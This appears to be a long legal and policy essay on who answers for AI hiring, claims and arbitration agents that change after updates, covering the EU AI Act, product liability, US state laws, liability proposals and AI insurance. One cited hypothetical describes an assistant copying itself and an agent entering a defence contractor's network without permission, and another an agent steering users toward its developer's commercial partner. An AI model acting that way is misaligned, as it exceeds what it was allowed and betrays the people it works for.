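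The court found that this arbitrator had "delegated part of his decision-making power", according to *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026). It did not forbid arbitrators to use AI. It ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days (Law360, *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision*, 2026).

The invented citations made the delegation easy to prove. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI without such obvious signs. If an arbitrator approved a well-drafted award after ten minutes, nothing in the text would look unusual. The platform may have a record of the arbitrator's edits, but the losing party would struggle to get it. Under the association's rules, parties agree not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff as witnesses, and the association decides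 which documents are too confidential to release.

The two situations also differ in consent. Parties who choose the AI Arbitrator have agreed to an AI draft, so they would find it hard to object to its use. They have also been promised that a human will review and finalise the draft, so a challenge would probably concern whether the human arbitrator exercised independent judgment, one of the grounds Law360 expected in 2025.

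### Narrow appeals and no liability

In the United States, a court can set aside an award for reasons such as fraud, evident partiality, serious procedural misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. An ordinary mistake about the facts or the law is not enough. Drift alone would not be enough either, because the subcontractor who lost in September received an award that an arbitrator could reasonably have made. Akin Gump notes that if the winner tries to enforce an award abroad, the losing party could also argue that it was not "made by arbitrators", as the main international treaty on enforcement requires, or that it offends public policy.

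Parties may also learn of a fault too late to challenge their awards. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a party generally has three months to challenge an award. If the association discovered in March that an October update had introduced a fault, parties who received their awards in October or November would already have missed the deadline. The association's rules give them no other way to reopen the decision. The arbitrator can correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors that a party raises within ten business days.

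The parties also cannot sue for their losses. They agree that neither the association nor the arbitrator is liable for any action or omission connected to the case. American courts also generally give arbitrators and arbitration institutions immunity for their decisions, much as they do for judges. The usual justification is that a decision-maker who fears a lawsuit from the losing side cannot judge independently. This is a convincing reason to protect the arbitrator's choice between two readings of a contract, but a weaker one to protect the association if it releases an update without testing it, since that is a decision about a product and not about who should win.

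The rules do not give the same protection to the model's developer or to McKinsey. A party suing either would have to prove that a particular change caused the loss, even though a human had approved the award.

The arbitrator is therefore formally responsible, despite being the person least able to detect drift. The arbitrator sees individual drafts, does not choose the model and has no access to results from rerunning old cases. The association can compare versions and delay an update. European law places heavier duties on those who supply and use some AI systems for dispute resolution. The parties consented to the process without agreeing to a particular version of the AI.

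The association could take on more of this responsibility without giving up its immunity. Its rules could require the association to decide each case with the version of the AI in use at filing, and to tell affected parties when it finds a serious fault. The rules could also let both sides agree to a fresh review by another arbitrator. The parties would need to agree to this before either knew the result, because the winner would have little reason to agree afterwards.

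## European and state laws on AI systems that change after release

The American Arbitration Association's rules don't prohibit it from updating the AI Arbitrator partway through a case. In the European Union, an institution that did this might have to reassess the whole system first. The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes some AI systems as high-risk and requires the companies that supply and use them to keep checking them after release. US states have mostly limited how far defendants can blame the software instead. These laws are good evidence of who is responsible for a changed agent, but not of how well the rules work, because the main European duties don't apply until December 2027.

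### Which decisions the AI Act covers

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, explain how to read the list. The final version is due at the end of 2026, according to Ciarb's *We have signed a letter to the EU Commission about AI*.

| Use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Filtering job applications or evaluating candidates | Yes |
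| Assessing risk or setting prices in life and health insurance | Yes |
| Handling insurance claims | Not by itself, under the draft guidelines |
| Deciding on public benefits or healthcare for a public authority | Yes |
| Helping arbitrators apply the law to the facts | Yes, if the outcome has legal effects for the parties |

A hiring tool can be high-risk under the EU AI Act even if a recruiter makes the final decision. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, the test is whether the tool's output heavily influences who advances. Workday's argument that its customers' recruiters decide whom to reject would therefore not be enough to take a tool outside the Act. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human decision, but not those that profile people, as most candidate rankings do.

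Claims handling is the largest gap in the high-risk rules. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* explains that the draft guidelines exclude systems used only for claims management, so a system like Allianz's Project Nemo would not be covered. A tool like nH Predict is harder to classify. The draft defines risk assessment to include deciding whether to "deny, revoke or deliver services related to health and life insurance", and a patient's lawyer could argue that this covers a tool that ends payment for nursing care. The insurer would reply that it was handling a claim under an existing policy, and it would have the better argument because of the exclusion for claims management.

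Arbitration is more clearly covered. The draft counts it as a form of alternative dispute resolution, according to the law firm Aceris Law, and Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* notes that the proceedings must produce legal effects for the parties. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk gives software that drafts judicial decisions as an example of a high-risk system, and the AI Arbitrator does similar work in arbitration. Ciarb and 15 other arbitral institutions have asked the Commission to exclude purely administrative AI. This could be hard to define, because the AI Arbitrator also selects the human arbitrator, which may look administrative but can affect who wins.

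### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons.

The postponement covers the definition of high-risk systems, the standards they must meet, and most of the duties of vendors and deployers. The vendor's duty to monitor a system after release was not postponed and has applied since August 2026. But that duty consists of checking a high-risk system against the postponed standards, so it will have little practical effect before December 2027.

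Systems already on the market by then get a grace period that lasts until their design changes significantly. The table shows how this works for three hiring tools that each receive a new model in their seventh month.

| Tool launched | Model replaced | Do the high-risk duties apply after the update? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | July 2027 | No |
| July 2027 | January 2028 | Only if the update is a significant change to the design |
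| January 2028 | July 2028 | Yes |

The grace period gives vendors a reason to launch before December 2027 and then describe every update as minor. But a vendor that relies on a developer's model can't keep its product unchanged for long, because developers eventually shut down even dated versions of their models. A tool launched in November 2027 would probably need a new model within a year or two. If the tool is intended for public authorities, its vendor and the authorities that use it have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if the tool never changes.

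### Monitoring, logs and incident reports

The Act puts most duties on the "provider", the company that places a system on the market or puts it into service under its own name. For a hiring product, this is usually the vendor. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, the provider must actively collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's standards. The provider must also write a monitoring plan, and the Commission must provide guidance and a template for it by 2 September 2027.

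The Act doesn't specify how often to test or what to measure, so a vendor might monitor only the overall selection rate. The Commission could close much of this gap by using its template to ask for a fixed set of cases, the system's original answers to them and a null test.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system according to the vendor's instructions and to assign competent people to oversee it. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must stop using it and tell the vendor and the authorities. They must also tell applicants that they are subject to a high-risk system, but need not tell them that its model has changed. Banks and insurers can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to financial institutions, so the Act may add little for them.

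The Act also sets different retention periods for two kinds of record that an investigator would need to combine. The amended text, set out in full in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the vendor to describe relevant changes over the system's life in its technical documentation and to keep that documentation for ten years. The system must also log events automatically, but vendors and deployers need to keep those logs only for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Years later, the logs needed to show how an old model treated applicants may be gone, even if the vendor can still show when it replaced that model.

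A vendor must report a serious incident to the authorities no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. Serious incidents include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination against job applicants could qualify even though nobody is physically hurt. Each rejection looks ordinary on its own, so a vendor will probably recognise such an incident only if it compares results for different groups of applicants before and after an update.

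### Planned changes and substantial modifications

Before release, a high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's standards. For hiring, insurance pricing and dispute resolution, the vendor does this assessment itself. If the system later undergoes a "substantial modification", the Act treats it as a new system that needs a new assessment.

A change counts as substantial under the AI Act if the original assessment did not foresee or plan it and it either affects the system's compliance with the standards or alters its intended purpose, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by a Brussels research centre that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft. A system that keeps learning after release can change without a new assessment if the vendor set out the changes in advance.

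CERRE applies the definition to a retailer that buys a tool to screen candidates for entry-level jobs.

| Change | Is it substantial? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses the tool for promotions, with staff records and a new video-analysis feature | Probably |
| The retailer uses it for every type of job | Unclear |
| The retailer retrains it on the latest year of applications | Unclear |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off, using the vendor's own settings | Unclear |
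| The vendor replaces the underlying model, which significantly affects accuracy | Depends on what the original assessment anticipated |

The last row describes the most common way a decision agent changes, and the answer depends largely on what the vendor wrote before launch. CERRE points out that vendors can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A vendor could write that it "may adopt newer models from time to time" and then argue that every replacement was planned. CERRE argues that even planned changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, but this helps only if the assessment sets measurable limits.

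For example, the vendor could store 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except for signs of age. Its plan could allow a new model only if the gap between older and younger applicants stays within two percentage points of its original value. An update that widened the gap by six points would fall outside the plan, whatever the vendor called it. The vendor has to compare each model with the original result, because comparing it with the previous model would let a series of small increases pass.

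Systems that feed into one another create a further difficulty. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery and another to set the threshold for alarms on the ward. The first system's vendor recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, and its scores become more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system is unchanged, but it was validated on the old scores and may now perform worse. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification, but their combined behaviour has drifted. The same could happen in a claims process with seven agents if just one received a new model.

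The Commission is still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE recommends that they list examples of changes that do and don't qualify, as existing guidance on medical software does. For language models, a rule based on measured behaviour would be safer than a list of technical changes, because a small edit to the instructions can change behaviour more than a new model can.

### When an employer becomes the provider

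A deployer that makes a substantial modification takes over the provider's duties for the modified system. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* applies the same rule to a company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one. If an employer connects a general chatbot to its job applications and asks for a ranked shortlist, the employer becomes the provider of a hiring tool and must assess it. CERRE considers the rule less clear when recruiters occasionally ask a general assistant to compare candidates. A strict reading would treat many employers as providers even though they never meant to build an AI system.

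The original provider must then help the new one. Since the 2026 amendments, this explicitly includes handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Developers of general models therefore have a reason to put such a statement in their terms. An employer that ignored it would take on the provider's duties without any right to help.

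When a vendor builds its product on a developer's model, the two must agree in writing what information, technical access and assistance the developer will supply. The Act doesn't explicitly require the agreement to promise notice of every model update, but a vendor could hardly keep its product compliant without that notice. Breaches of these duties to cooperate can now lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

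Nobody has settled who is responsible if a developer replaces the model behind an unchanged name and a vendor's product becomes discriminatory as a result. Article 25 applies to any "third party" that substantially modifies a high-risk system, so on a literal reading the developer could become the provider. A regulator is more likely to hold the vendor responsible, at least if the vendor chose a model name that the developer openly reassigns to new versions, because the vendor could have used a fixed version and tested its replacement first.

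### The Product Liability Directive

The AI Act lets authorities fine companies and order corrections, but it doesn't compensate people harmed by those companies. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) does, without requiring proof that anyone was careless. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). It applies to products placed on the market after that date.

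The directive counts software as a product, including software that customers use online, and its recitals treat AI providers as manufacturers, as EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* shows. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale, but not if the defect came from an update within its control.

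A manufacturer's control includes updates that it authorises someone else to supply. A vendor that let its product switch automatically to a developer's newest model would therefore struggle to deny responsibility for the result. The developer could be liable too. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the maker of a defective component is liable for the damage when that component made the whole product defective. A company that substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control takes on the manufacturer's liability.

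The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. For example, a tool might predict that a patient needs only ten more days in a nursing facility. The insurer then stops paying after ten days, and the patient goes home and breaks a hip. If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the toolmaker to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. If the toolmaker refuses, the court must presume that the tool was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. The toolmaker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

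A European court could also refuse to order the release of the data, rules and source code that the Minnesota court denied the nH Predict patients. But if it did order the release of evidence, a toolmaker that withheld it would risk losing on the question of whether its product was defective.

The hip injury matters in this example because the directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. According to the recitals, purely financial loss and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves.

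| What happens after the software changes | Can the person claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A hiring tool wrongly rejects an applicant, who loses a salary | No, the loss is purely financial |
| A hiring tool begins to reject older applicants more often | No, discrimination alone does not count |
| A claims agent refuses to pay for food that spoiled in a power cut | No, the power cut damaged the food and the refusal only cost money |
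| A rejected applicant develops a medically recognised depression | Possibly, including earnings lost through the illness |
| A patient is injured after an insurer's tool ends nursing care too early | Possibly, if the tool was defective and caused the injury |

The directive therefore does almost nothing for the people whom a drifting decision agent is most likely to harm. A separate 2022 proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped some of them by making fault-based claims easier to prove. National law would still have decided which losses counted. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

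Rejected applicants can still use anti-discrimination law. Under the EU's employment equality directive of 2000, if an applicant establishes facts that suggest age discrimination, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate. Those facts can be hard to find. In *Meister*, a 2012 case about a rejected software developer, the EU's Court of Justice held that applicants have no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, but that an employer's complete refusal to give information can count as part of the evidence against it.

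### The defences that US states have removed

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If a vendor's agent drifted into marking down candidates with long careers, the vendor could not escape liability by arguing that the agent had learned to do this without being told to.

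Under AB 316, the vendor can still argue that the update did not cause the rejections, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that the developer or employer shares the blame. Each argument depends on evidence about what changed and when. The law also creates no new right to sue, so applicants still need a claim under another law.

For hiring, that law is usually California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Regulations in force since 1 October 2025 confirm that it covers automated tools, and that a company can be an employer's agent when it screens applicants on the employer's behalf. A court deciding whether an employer tried to avoid discrimination can consider the quality, scope and recency of its bias testing, and how it responded to the results, so a good test from January would be weak evidence about a model introduced in July. New York City's Local Law 144, by contrast, lets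 employers rely on an audit for a year. California employers must also keep data from automated decision systems for four years.

Connecticut's 2026 law bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, as Mills reported. Employers can still argue that no discrimination took place.

Colorado's AI Act is a less certain guide to current law. The legislature passed it in 2024, postponed it to 30 June 2026 before its duties had begun, and kept debating whether to replace it, so employers would need to check for later amendments before relying on the original text. That text deals with updates directly. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and presumed they had if they followed its procedures. Deployers had to assess a system's impact every year and within 90 days of an intentional and substantial modification. Like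 the EU's rules, the Act made an exception for learning that the company had planned and assessed in advance. Only the state's attorney general could enforce it.

| Law | Defence it removes | What a defendant can still argue |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | The AI caused the harm autonomously | The AI did not cause the harm, nobody could have foreseen it, or others share the blame |
| California's employment regulations | None expressly | The practice is job-related, or recent testing showed no problem |
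| Connecticut's 2026 law | The employer used AI | No discrimination took place |
| Colorado's 2024 text | None | The company followed the required procedures and so took reasonable care |

None of these rules settles who pays when the developer, vendor and employer all contributed to the harm. An employer in California might agree that the AI's autonomy is no excuse but still blame the vendor, which could then blame the developer.

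### An update in month seven

In a hypothetical case, a vendor launches a hiring tool in January 2028 and sells it to 20 employers. Each employer receives 50 applications a month from people over 40. The tool advances 27% of these older applicants and 30% of younger ones. In July, the developer replaces the underlying model, and the rate for older applicants falls to 21% while the rate for younger ones stays the same. Across all 20 employers, 60 fewer older applicants advance each month.

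The vendor is better placed than any single employer to notice the change. Each employer loses only three older applicants a month, which is hard to distinguish from chance. By July it has records of 300 older applicants under the old model, too few to give it an 80% chance of detecting a six-point fall from its own figures. Waiting longer doesn't solve this, because the uncertainty about the old rate never shrinks. The vendor has records of 6,000. If it can pool them, it needs only about 390 older applicants under the new model, which takes less than two weeks. By testing the new model on stored applications, the vendor could find the change before the model was used on any real applicant.

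The vendor also needs to know or at least estimate the applicants' ages. European data protection law doesn't give age the special protection it gives to race or health. To check for racial bias, the vendor could use a 2026 amendment that lets companies process such sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect bias. The amendment sets safeguards and requires companies to delete the data afterwards.

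In the European Union, the developer must keep its documentation up to date for companies that build on its model, and give the vendor whatever their written agreement requires. If the agreement requires notice of updates, the vendor can test the new model before using it. The vendor then has to decide whether it planned for such a change in its original assessment. A six-point fall for older applicants would be strong evidence that the update affects compliance, so an unplanned update would probably require a new assessment.

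Once the vendor finds the fall, it must correct the tool or withdraw it, and inform the employers. If the rejections amount to unlawful discrimination, the vendor must also report them as a serious incident. An employer that has reason to suspect the problem must stop using the tool and tell the vendor and the authorities. National authorities would normally supervise the vendor, but the EU's AI Office would generally do so if the vendor and the developer belonged to the same corporate group.

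Timing also affects the evidence. An employer that keeps its logs for only six months could delete the last records of the old model by the end of December. If an applicant complained in January 2029, the employer might have no earlier results to compare with the new ones. An employer in California would have to keep the old model's records until 2032.

| | Developer | Vendor | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
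| EU: duties | Keep model documentation current; supply what the contract requires | Record and assess the change, monitor results, correct faults and report serious incidents | Monitor the tool, keep logs for at least six months, report risks and suspend use |
| EU: compensation | None under the Product Liability Directive for a lost job | None under the Product Liability Directive for a lost job | Possible under national equality law |
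| California | Can't blame the AI's autonomy | Can't blame the AI's autonomy; may be liable as the employer's agent | Keep records for four years; answer for unjustified disparate impact |
| Connecticut | Bar on the AI defence is aimed at employers | Bar on the AI defence is aimed at employers | Can't use AI as a defence to a discrimination claim |
| Colorado's 2024 text | Probably few duties for a general-purpose model | Tell the attorney general and its customers about discrimination within 90 days of discovery | Reassess within 90 days of a substantial update; report discrimination within 90 days of discovery |

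The California rules do not require anyone to report the fall to a regulator, so it may become known only if an applicant sues. The European rules require a report, but they don't oblige any of the 20 employers to reopen the roughly three applications a month that the old model would have advanced at each employer.

A 55-year-old whom the tool rejected in August could ask the European employer for an explanation. The AI Act gives people this right when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them. The employer would have to describe the tool's role and the main reasons for the decision, but would not have to say that the same application would have led to an interview in June.

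## Proposals for liability and insurance when agents change

The rejected applicant in that example can at least identify the employer, but it is harder to decide who is liable when an agent copies itself, works with other companies' agents and receives a new model partway through the job. Legal scholars have proposed ways to deal with this, and insurers have begun to sell policies that pay when an AI system's performance falls. These proposals and policies cover who would pay for a harmful change, but someone still has to prove that the change happened.

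### Thin and thick identity

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that liability needs a stable party, and that AI agents often don't provide one. In their opening example, a user asks an assistant to speed up their home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and calls on other companies' models, and one of these agents connects to a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time investigators arrive, some of the agents no longer exist.

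The paper distinguishes two kinds of identity for AI agents. Thin identity ties each action to a human who can answer for it, much as banks must know who their customers are. Thick identity singles out the agent itself as a lasting unit with consistent goals, so that the law can penalise it directly.

Arbel and colleagues consider thin identity insufficient because the people behind an agent often cannot predict or supervise what it does. They compare the agent to a shop employee who commits murder for private reasons. The law punishes not just the employer but also the employee, who could most easily have prevented the crime. They argue that an AI agent that pursues goals will also respond to penalties, whether or not it is conscious.

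A penalty has to fall on the agent whose behaviour it is meant to change. If Anna always takes the blame for her identical twin Betty, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not change what Betty does.

### A claims agent with a new model and an empty memory

Suppose an insurer's claims agent refuses a valid claim in March. The insurer replaces the agent's model in July and clears its memory in September, and the claimant sues in November.

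The agent keeps its thin identity through both changes. The insurer ran the agent throughout, so the claimant knows whom to sue and does not have to show that the agent is still the same one. However, the claimant needs the insurer's change log to find out which model refused the claim.

Thick identity is much less certain. Arbel and colleagues compare the problem to the Ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one until no originals remain. If the new model asks for receipts more often, it could be a new agent or the old one behaving more strictly. Copying makes this harder to settle. If the insurer had kept the March version for home claims and used the new model only for travel claims, either could count as the agent's successor. A penalty in November also comes too late to deter a model that the insurer stopped using in July.

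### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Every action would need a digital certificate, so that it could be traced to a publicly registered owner. The AI manager holding the main key could give other agents limited permissions, such as reading claims but not paying them. The A-corp would keep its legal identity when its models changed, just as a company does when its employees change.

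The paper predicts that this arrangement would produce thick identity. Agents need money and computing power to achieve their goals, so a manager would share control of the A-corp's assets only with agents whose goals matched its own. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of money and disappear.

This argument is weak for drift, because a manager can refuse to give its key to an unreliable helper but may have no say when a developer replaces the manager's own model. The new model would control the same assets even if its goals were different. The incentives could also work against claimants. If an insurer paid an A-corp to keep costs down, a stricter agent would earn more until somebody proved that its refusals were wrong.

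The A-corp's owner would normally lose no more than the amount invested. For example, if a vendor put $50,000 into an A-corp whose hiring agent then caused $400,000 in losses, applicants could recover only $50,000 from the A-corp. They might get more from the employer, or from the vendor if a court decided that the vendor had underfunded the A-corp. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability partly because it would encourage companies to adopt A-corps, but they are open to changing it. A minimum level of capital or compulsory insurance would protect applicants better.

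### Keeping responsibility with people and firms

Many legal scholars reject holding agents themselves responsible. Arbel and colleagues quote Jack Balkin, who sees the key question as how to divide rights and duties among human beings. Li, writing as an actuary in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, says it "is not in serious dispute" that agents are tools and their owners answer for them. But Li considers the price of insuring agents unsettled, because they behave unpredictably and leave sparse records.

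Burgess (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, using Promise Theory, which models cooperation between independent agents. Whoever accepts a service is responsible for how they use it, so responsibility passes from the model's provider to the agent's owner and user. By this reasoning, an insurer that adopts a new model is responsible for its decisions. The reasoning is less convincing when a developer changes a model without notice, because the insurer had no chance to refuse the change. Burgess also says that responsibility could extend to the agents themselves where nobody can practically trace a decision to a human.

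Keeping firms responsible is the better approach for agents that screen applicants or assess claims. An employer or insurer is easy to find, usually has money, and can test the agent or switch it off. A firm can also detect drift by rerunning stored cases, even though nobody can supervise every decision, as Arbel and colleagues point out. Their proposal is more useful where an agent's owner is anonymous, bankrupt or beyond a court's reach.

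### A duty of loyalty for consumer agents

Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford University, also want companies to bear the responsibility. They propose that developers and deployers of consumer agents owe users a duty of loyalty, like the one a lawyer owes a client. Congress would have to create this duty, starting with fields such as healthcare and finance. The companies would have four obligations:

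1. Disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent.
2. Prevent the agent from steering users towards the company's own products or partners against their interests.
3. Use data from the agent's work only for the user's task, unless the user consents to something else.
4. Obtain consent before certain high-stakes actions.

The brief places the duty on companies because software is not a legal person and has no assets with which to pay a judgment.

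A duty of loyalty to users would help if someone's insurance-shopping agent began, after an update, to favour an insurer that pays commission to the agent's developer. It would do little for the people most exposed to drift in decision agents, such as insurance claimants and job applicants, because the users in those cases are the insurer and the employer.

Genasci Smith and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely see such steering and usually lose too little to sue. They want companies to report unauthorised actions, financial damage and major departures from instructions to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. But a slow change in recommendations might never look like an incident. They also propose credentials that show whom an agent represents, which company runs it and what it may do. These would provide thin identity without creating a new kind of corporation.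 State law became weaker in one respect in May 2026, when Colorado replaced its AI Act with narrower rules centred on transparency.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who has a reason to monitor | What a claimant needs to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-corp | The A-corp; its owner up to the amount invested, or more if a court allows it | The AI manager and the owner | A signed action by the A-corp wrongfully caused the harm |
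| Responsibility of people and firms | The developer, vendor or deployer, depending on the law | Any firm that expects to pay | The firm was responsible for the agent, and its decision was unlawful |
| Duty of loyalty | The developer or deployer of a consumer agent | Those companies, and the FTC if it receives incident reports | The agent acted for the claimant but served the company's interests |

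A signed record or credential can prove who acted, but a claim based on drift would still require comparing versions to show that an earlier one would have decided differently.

### AI exclusions in liability insurance

Winning a lawsuit is of little use if the defendant cannot pay, so claimants also depend on the defendant's insurance. Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, and insurers covered some AI losses by default. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*).

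In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for commercial general liability (CGL) policies. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the definition of generative AI covers trained systems that can "create content or responses". A claims agent built on a language model clearly meets this definition, but lawyers could argue over whether a statistical model that only predicts the length of a nursing stay creates a "response".

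Nobody knows how many policies contain these exclusions. Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance, counted 2,369 records of AI exclusions in force in state filings by 31 July, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). A filing only lets an insurer use an exclusion, but the title of a later article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), treats filings as policies. In July, one of the people who wrote the ISO forms did not know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

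The ISO forms will probably matter little to rejected job applicants, because general liability policies mainly cover injuries and damaged property, not lost salaries. They could matter to a patient who breaks a hip after a tool ends nursing care too early. An exclusion from the insurer Berkley is more relevant to hiring and claims decisions, because it was written for policies that cover professional errors and directors' liability. It removes cover for any actual or alleged use of AI and for failures in a company's AI policies and procedures.

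These exclusions could discourage companies from keeping good records. Under CG 40 47, an insurer may refuse to pay even if AI did only a small part of the work. A change log that links an injury to a model update would help the injured person prove the case against the company, but it would also help the insurer avoid paying the claim.

Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, warned that the exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty". Marsh is a broker that earns money by arranging cover, but the concern is reasonable because, as of July, no leading court case had established how to interpret the exclusions.

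### Policies that pay when performance falls

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI that performs worse than expected, as Munich Re has done since 2018. According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a vendor can insure the performance it guarantees to customers, and a company can insure its own losses from a model it uses. Companies can also buy cover for lawsuits, including those that allege discrimination.

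In March 2026 Mosaic Insurance described a policy it offers with Munich Re. The policy pays up to €15 million when a system misses an accuracy target written into the contract. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* gives the example of a tool promised to identify at least 98% of fraudulent transactions.

The start-up Armilla sells insurance that covers legal fees and damages when a customer or other outsider sues over an AI tool that has underperformed. A single mistake is not enough for a payout. The insurer must judge that the tool's performance has fallen below initial expectations, which gives the insurer some control over when it has to pay. *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a Financial Times article that Armilla republished, gives the example of a chatbot whose share of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%.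 Armilla has since raised its coverage limit to $25 million, according to FF News' *Armilla AI Raises Lloyd's-Backed Coverage to $25M* (2026).

These policies come closer to insuring drift than ordinary ones do. A broker at Lockton, which sells Armilla's cover, says in the same article that typical technology policies would not normally cover errors caused by a model's adaptation. All these descriptions come from companies with a commercial interest, and the outcome of a dispute would depend on the wording of the contract.

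### Illustration: a harmful shift that triggers no payment

In an invented example, a policy insures a claims agent at 95% accuracy and pays if accuracy falls below 90%. The agent decides 10,000 claims a year, including 1,000 from people writing in a second language. After an update, it begins to misread their claims.

| Claimants | Claims | Correct before the update | Correct after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
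| First-language writers | 9,000 | 8,550 (95%) | 8,550 (95%) |
| Second-language writers | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 850 (85%) |
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 (95%) | 9,400 (94%) |

The policy pays nothing, although errors for second-language writers have tripled from 50 to 150. If b is the accuracy for this group, then:

overall accuracy = 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × b

This falls to 90% only when b reaches 45%, so the agent could get more than half of this group's claims wrong without triggering a payment.

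Overall accuracy also gives wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals equal weight. Suppose an update changes the agent's errors from 250 of each kind to 100 wrongful approvals and 400 wrongful refusals. Accuracy stays at 95%, but 150 more people are refused money they are owed, while the company running the agent saves money.

A separate threshold for each group would catch the first problem, but small groups produce noisy results. The agent decides about 83 claims a month from second-language writers. Even if its true accuracy stayed at 95%, its measured accuracy would have about a one-in-four chance of falling below 90% in at least one month of the year. Measuring over a full year would avoid these false alarms but could leave the fault in place for months. Testing the agent on a large stored set of such claims after every update would be faster.

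### Who receives the money and who monitors

Insurance against a company's own losses pays the company, and insurance for a vendor's guarantee compensates the vendor's customers. Neither compensates a person whose claim the agent wrongly refused. Liability insurance can cover that person's losses, but usually only after they discover the mistake and seek compensation.

Performance insurance also requires correct answers to check a model against. Mosaic compares a model's predictions with what happened, which works for fraud detection or property valuation. It works poorly for hiring, because nobody learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. A tool that became too strict could still look excellent when judged only on the people hired.

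Insurers have a financial reason to watch for the failures they cover. Munich Re bases its premium on a model's quality and the stability of its performance, and Mosaic requires past results before it offers cover. These terms could lead companies to keep records they would otherwise neglect. But if a policy pays out only when performance falls below 90%, the insurer has little reason to investigate a fall to 94%. Generous cover also gives a company less reason to prevent larger falls. Companies with the riskiest systems may also be the keenest to buy, a problem known as adverse selection. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, found hints of it in a survey of businesses.

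An insurance policy designed to cover drift would require a change log and a fixed set of cases, and would count wrongful refusals separately for each group. It would also cost more, because the insurer would have to pay in cases like the one above.
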